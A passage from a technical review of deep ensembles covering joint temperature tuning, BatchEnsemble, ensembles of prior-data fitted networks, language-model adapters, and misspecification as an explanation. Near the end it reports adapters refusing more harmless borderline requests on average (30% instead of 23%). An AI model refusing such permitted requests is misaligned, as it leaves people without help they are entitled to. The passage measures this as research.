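The gain does show up on held-out data, and the ensemble loss works well there if it sets only a few numbers. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared tuning each network separately with tuning the whole ensemble. They tuned the strength of weight decay, the point at which to stop training, and the temperature, which divides a network's scores before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the predictions more confident.

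Suppose two classifiers use different clues, and each clue independently points to the right one of two equally likely classes 80% of the time. Each classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 80%, matching its accuracy. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, but the average of their probabilities is still 80%. A temperature of 1/2 raises each classifier's 80% to 94%, so the average matches their accuracy when they agree, and it remains at 50% when they disagree. This raises each classifier's own expected log loss from 0.500 to 0.615 but lowers the ensemble's from 0.429 to 0.374. Tuning each classifier separately would leave the temperature at 1.

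In tests on image, graph, tabular and text classification, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that joint tuning generally matched or improved on separate tuning, though the size of the improvement varied a lot between tasks. Early stopping and temperature clearly benefited, while weight decay mainly affected calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

Joint tuning needs data that no member has trained on, which leaves less for training. Giving each member its own held-out set makes the members more diverse but leaves no data for scoring the whole ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compromise with partly overlapping held-out sets.

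### A cheap ensemble that hardly disagrees

An ensemble of M networks needs about M times as much computation and storage as one network. BatchEnsemble reduces these requirements by having all members share one weight matrix W in each layer. Each member has its own learned number for every row and every column of W, and multiplies the row or column by that number. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need 1,008,000 numbers, compared with 4 million for four separate networks.

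Zamyatin and colleagues compared it with a deep ensemble and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off each time and averages the predictions. They tested the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and heavily corrupted ones. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the members agree and grows as they disagree more.

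| Method | Log loss, ordinary images | Log loss, corrupted images | Disagreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.237 | 2.545 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.230 | 2.357 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.210 | 2.054 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.152 | 1.682 | 0.176 |

The log loss falls as the disagreement rises. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the four BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights and almost never disagreed.

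Zamyatin and colleagues link this to a proof that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings open to independent networks. The proof does not explain the agreement, however, because BatchEnsemble can give each member its own block of units by setting some multipliers to zero, making the members separate, narrower networks. Training evidently does not find such solutions. BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results, which Zamyatin and colleagues attribute largely to wider and deeper networks and longer training.

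BatchEnsemble's failure is consistent with the harm from forced disagreement. Separately trained networks disagree because each run makes its own errors, and averaging cancels these. Forcing networks to disagree adds new errors. BatchEnsemble's members share nearly all their weights, so they also share their errors, which averaging cannot cancel.

### Unlimited training data

With ordinary data, one can't easily tell whether networks disagree because the data are limited or because training is random. Prior-data fitted networks make this easier to study. Researchers train them on unlimited synthetic data sets drawn from a chosen prior. Given a new data set and an input, such a network directly outputs an approximation of the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution for that prior.

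Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, first compared the network's approximation with a long sampling run, using a prior simple enough to allow one, and found the two very close. They then trained several networks on separate synthetic data. Averaging the networks removes the Jensen gap between them but not the errors they share.

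As the number of training data sets M grew, the error due to limited data shrank at roughly the expected rate of 1/M. Disagreement between networks fell quickly at first but flattened after about 10,000 data sets. From there, the share of predictions on which two networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Increasing the network size from 1.5 to 9 million parameters reduced this share from 7.5% to 5.9%. Hülskamp and colleagues find that the disagreement is concentrated on a small fraction of inputs, and suggest that these inputs are rare under the prior and so contribute little to training.

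On 30 real classification data sets with 1,000 training rows, ensembles improved the log predictive density by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member, and the gain was smallest for the largest networks. An ensemble of eight networks roughly matched one network of the next larger size. The networks had about 1.5, 2, 7.5 or 9 million parameters, so the ensembles had two to seven times as many parameters as the single network they matched.

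Ensembles can be faster to train, though, because their members can be trained at the same time. Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight full-size networks of 27.5 million parameters, each for 27.5% of the steps used for the published network. The ensemble scored 1552 on a benchmark rating and the published network 1575, a difference within the margin of error. The ensemble took about 37% of the time but 2.2 times as many training steps in total.

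Hülskamp and colleagues also sampled around each trained network, as Sommer and Rügamer recommend. This improved on the ensemble by at most 0.42%, far less than in the image experiments. The gain may be small because so much synthetic training data leaves little uncertainty within each mode.

### Adapters for language models

An ensemble of full language models would be very expensive. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, instead keep one language model frozen and train several adapters, small sets of additional weights that modify it. Their loss for one training example is

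−(1/α) log E_Q[ p_θ(x)^α ]

At α = 1 this is the ensemble loss, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the average member loss. Each adapter learns from an example in proportion to p_θ(x)^α, so adapters specialise in the examples they already predict well.

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues show that a small spread around the best single member in some direction lowers the expected loss when α times the score variance exceeds the curvature in that direction. For the instrument with variance 4, this happens when α is above 1/4. The best normal Q then has variance 4 − 1/α, which is 3 at α = 1 and 2.75 at α = 0.8.

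For language models, α also has to keep one adapter from doing nearly all the learning from an example. If one adapter predicts a 200-token answer better by 0.05 nats per token, the total difference is 10 nats. The better adapter then learns from that answer about 22,000 times as strongly as the other at α = 1, and still about 3,000 times as strongly at α = 0.8. Setting α = 0.8 therefore hardly reduces specialisation on long answers.

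With eight adapters evaluated on a broad test of knowledge, α = 0.8 produced specialists, while α = 0 produced adapters that all performed alike. The specialists' gains came mainly from questions that the frozen model had answered incorrectly.

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues also trained ten adapters on people's preferences between answers and measured how often the adapters refused requests. On harmless requests that models often mistake for dangerous ones, raising α from 0 to 0.8 roughly doubled the variance of refusals between adapters in all three language models, for instance from 0.054 to 0.118 in one of them. On toxic requests, the variance hardly changed. Disagreement between the adapters therefore marks the borderline cases, but the adapters also refused more of these harmless requests on average, 30% instead of 23% in the same model. At α = 0 the loss separates into one term per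 adapter, so the experiment compares jointly trained adapters with an ordinary ensemble, not with one larger adapter.

### Is misspecification the right explanation?

Misspecification is probably not the main reason ensembles of large classifiers work. If the network is flexible enough to produce any class probabilities at every input, any average of networks is also in the model class, so it cannot beat the best network in that class. Averaging then helps only because training on limited data does not find the best network, and finds a different one each time.

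A direct way to test whether the average lies outside the class is to train a single network to imitate it. In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained ten networks to classify short frames of speech. A single network classified 58.9% of the frames correctly, and the ensemble 61.1%. Another network of the same size, trained to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities, reached 60.8%. So the class contained a network nearly as accurate as the average, but ordinary training had not found it.

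In text generation, averaging the probabilities of whole answers creates dependence between their parts, as averaging over pairs of coin flips does. A single flexible language model can also represent this dependence, because it predicts each token from the earlier ones. It can learn to infer from the start of an answer which specialist would have written it, and so reproduce the average by itself.

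Misspecification remains a good explanation when something limits the predictions a single network can make. A small network or adapter may be unable to represent the ensemble's average prediction, which fits the finding that forcing members to disagree helps only small networks. The clearest case is a regression network that assumes normal noise of fixed variance, which cannot represent two separate branches of outcomes at the same input, however large it is. Averaging the predictive distributions of several such networks can represent both branches, as in Morningstar and colleagues' regression tests.

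The prior-data fitted networks are a less clear case. These classifiers still disagree with one another despite having practically unlimited data. Hülskamp and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to training runs that end at different solutions, but they cannot rule out that networks of this size are unable to represent the target.
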